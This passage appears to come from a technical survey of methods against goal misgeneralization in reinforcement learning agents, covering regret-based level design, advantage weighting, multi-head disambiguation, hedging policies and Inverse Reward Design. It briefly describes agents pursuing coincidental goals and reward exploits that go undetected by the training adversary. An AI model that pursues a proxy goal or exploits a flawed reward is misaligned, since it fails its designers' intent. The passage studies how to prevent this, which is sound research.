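The experiments used three small maze games. With ordinary random sampling, agents learned the intended goal only when at least about 10% of levels distinguished it from the coincidental one in two games, or about 1% in the third. Much longer training in the third game helped only slightly. The strongest regret-based method, which also edits levels to make similar ones, worked well at every nonzero share of these distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

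That version calculated the best possible score for each level exactly, which is rarely feasible outside simple games. When the adversary used the highest score the agent had achieved on a level, the method did worse than random sampling in a game with keys and chests. The agent rarely scored well by chance on levels with few chests, so its highest scores there were below what was possible, and the adversary did not detect the agent's mistakes.

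Training can also stall once the agent can't reduce its regret on the levels where it is highest, because the adversary keeps choosing those levels even if the agent could still improve on others. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem and introduces a refined method that kept learning in such cases.

These methods require a way to generate varied levels and a reward that is correct on them. An exploit that earns the maximum reward on every level has no regret, so the adversary is not rewarded for exposing it. The experiments trained game-playing networks from scratch. Applying the method to a language model could also concentrate training on errors in the answer key. If the best possible score on a math problem is always 1, the adversary will select problems the model fails, including those whose answer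 key is wrong.

### Giving rare failures more weight

Varied tasks produce failures, but a rare failure changes a policy only if it has enough weight in the update. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) studied this in agents with policy confounding, a problem in which an agent's own routines make some information redundant.

In one test, an agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and then opens a door at the other. It always starts near the key, so it almost always has the key when it reaches the door and can stop checking for it. If it then starts at the door without the key, it tries to open the door anyway.

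Policy gradient methods can weight an action by the total reward that follows or by its advantage. Suppose the agent goes only by its location, and let $P$ be the share of its experience at that location made up of one particular case, such as having the key and trying the door. The advantage of that case is

$$A = (1-P)\,(Q - Q_{\text{other}})$$

where $Q$ is the expected total reward in this case and $Q_{\text{other}}$ is the average over all other cases at the same location. The factor $1-P$ reduces the weight of whatever the agent does most often.

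For an agent that chooses the best action 90% of the time, trying the door with the key has a total reward of 1 but an advantage of 0.006. Trying it without the key has a total reward of 0 and an advantage of −0.994. An agent that learns from total rewards gets no correction from this failure, while one that learns from advantages gives it more than 150 times the weight of a success.

With unlimited data, training on advantages and training on total rewards would produce the same average update. They differ in practice because real batches are small and often contain no failures. In three gridworlds, agents trained on advantages coped when Suau forced them off their usual routes, while agents trained on total rewards didn't. Larger batches helped the agents trained on total rewards in two of the three gridworlds.

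Most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. This rescaling removed the benefit, and Suau suggests this is why PPO agents had failed in the earlier icy maze. The original GRPO also divides by a standard deviation, but within a group of attempts at the same problem, so this result may not carry over to language models. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks. If an agent has the key every time it reaches the door in training, its habit never causes a failure that could correct it.

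### Learning more than one explanation

Training tasks sometimes don't show which of two strategies is right. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, although training had not shown whether color or shape mattered.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains a single network to learn different explanations of the same training data. Suppose the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a network can label them all correctly by using either the animal or the background. The network is given two or more output layers, called heads, each of which must label the training pictures correctly. It is also given unlabeled pictures from the setting where it will be used, including some of cows on sand, and the heads are penalized for making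 statistically related predictions on these pictures.

Making the predictions independent encourages the heads to use different features. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work, because one head could use the same feature as the other and give the opposite answer. A person then labels the few pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the researchers keep the head that does best. In the fractions example, one head might strike out digits and another divide, and the correct answer to 13/36 would be enough to choose between them.

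In tests where a misleading feature predicted every training label perfectly, this method did better with four additional labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as usual. The tests used image and text classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels. A language model's possible solutions are much harder to compare in this way.

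Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to the coin game in *CoinRun*. Their agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without reward, and formed two hypotheses about what had earned reward in training: reaching the coin or reaching the end of the level. It could then pursue both goals, or a person could pick the right one by choosing between two pictures.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
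|---|---|
| Moving right at random heights | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Pursuing both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| Pursuing the hypothesis a person chose | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent did little better than one that just moved right. But the most successful agent also practiced on levels with moved coins, which the ordinary agent never did, so some of its gain may come from that practice. The algorithm is proprietary to Aligned AI, the company behind the paper, so the result is hard for others to check.

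### Hedging between possible worlds

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that when no person is available to say which explanation is right, an agent should hedge, even if hedging was never the best choice in training.

In one thought experiment, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through every window, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map. It eventually learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training favors the map. In new zoos, it may misread the map more than 5% of the time, and looking through the windows would then be better.

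The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot can't correctly interpret every new map. It could be in any of several worlds that fit its training experience equally well. The researchers call this problem an epistemic POMDP. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent can't observe everything that matters. Here, the robot can't observe which world it is in.

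One of their experiments shows how a policy that is certain of its choice can fail. An agent has to label a picture and loses a point for each wrong guess until it gets the label right. In training it learns to name the correct label immediately, so it has no reason to learn what to do after a mistake. On new pictures, it either guesses right the first time or repeats the same wrong guess indefinitely. It would do better to try the next most likely label after each failure.

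Even an agent that can't remember its earlier guesses should vary them. It should guess each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its belief in that label. If the agent is 80% sure of one label and 20% sure of another, it should guess them in a ratio of 2 to 1, and it will need 1.8 guesses on average. If it always guesses the more likely label, it will never finish in the one case out of five where the other label is correct.

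For more complex games, the researchers trained four policies together, each on a different random sample of the training levels. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. An action therefore remains available as long as one policy still gives it some probability. A penalty also keeps the four policies from becoming too different from the combined one.

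After training on 200 levels, this method scored higher on new levels than PPO in three of four games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in a maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the random starting policy. The combined policy avoided this decline. The four policies shared the training budget of a single PPO agent, but each needed its own graphics processor, and memory limits made adding more policies impractical.

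Methods that preserve entropy also keep alternatives available, but they do so whether or not the agent has reason to be unsure. Suppose an agent faces 20 forks in a row, and the goal is at either the far left or the far right. It should choose the first direction at random and then stick to it, which succeeds half the time. If it takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later fork, its chance of success falls to about 7%.

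The combined policy protects against having too few training levels, but probably not against a coincidence that all of them share. If the coin is always at the end, all four policies will learn to run there, whichever levels each one trains on. The tests used image-based game agents, so they don't show whether this kind of hedging would work for a language model's reasoning.

### Treating the reward as evidence

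*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind, whereas ordinary training treats it as the definition of success.

Their example is a robot whose designer rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The designer never thought of lava, so the reward doesn't penalize it. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behavior in the training environment:

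$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r^*]\big)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward the designer wrote and $r^*$ is the one they intended. The expectation is the intended reward for the behavior that $\tilde r$ produces in training, and $\beta$ is higher for a more competent designer. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible intended reward. Training contained no lava, so a reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it fit the evidence equally well. The robot considers both and chooses a route that does well even under whichever one scores it lower.

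In simulated grids, the cautious robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the written reward literally. In another test, which resembled shortcut learning, two sensors that had always agreed in training later disagreed about some squares, which looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The literal robot walked onto those squares, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognized. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into a known type of terrain. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target, which misled the literal robot. The sorting also made it harder for the cautious robot to work out which rewards fit the training behavior and how unsure of them it should be.

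This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a large pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer about unfamiliar things. The calculation requires solving many planning problems, and it works only if the set of possible rewards includes something close to the intended one. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to combine several rewards, each of which the designer wrote for a single environment.

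A reward for the true value and a reward for the result of striking out the shared digit would fit the answer key for the four fractions equally well. An agent that considered both rewards possible would have a reason to ask about 13/36, where they favor different answers. To apply this to a language model, developers would need a workable set of possible rewards for free-form text, whereas the robot's rewards were weighted sums of at most 50 measurements per square.
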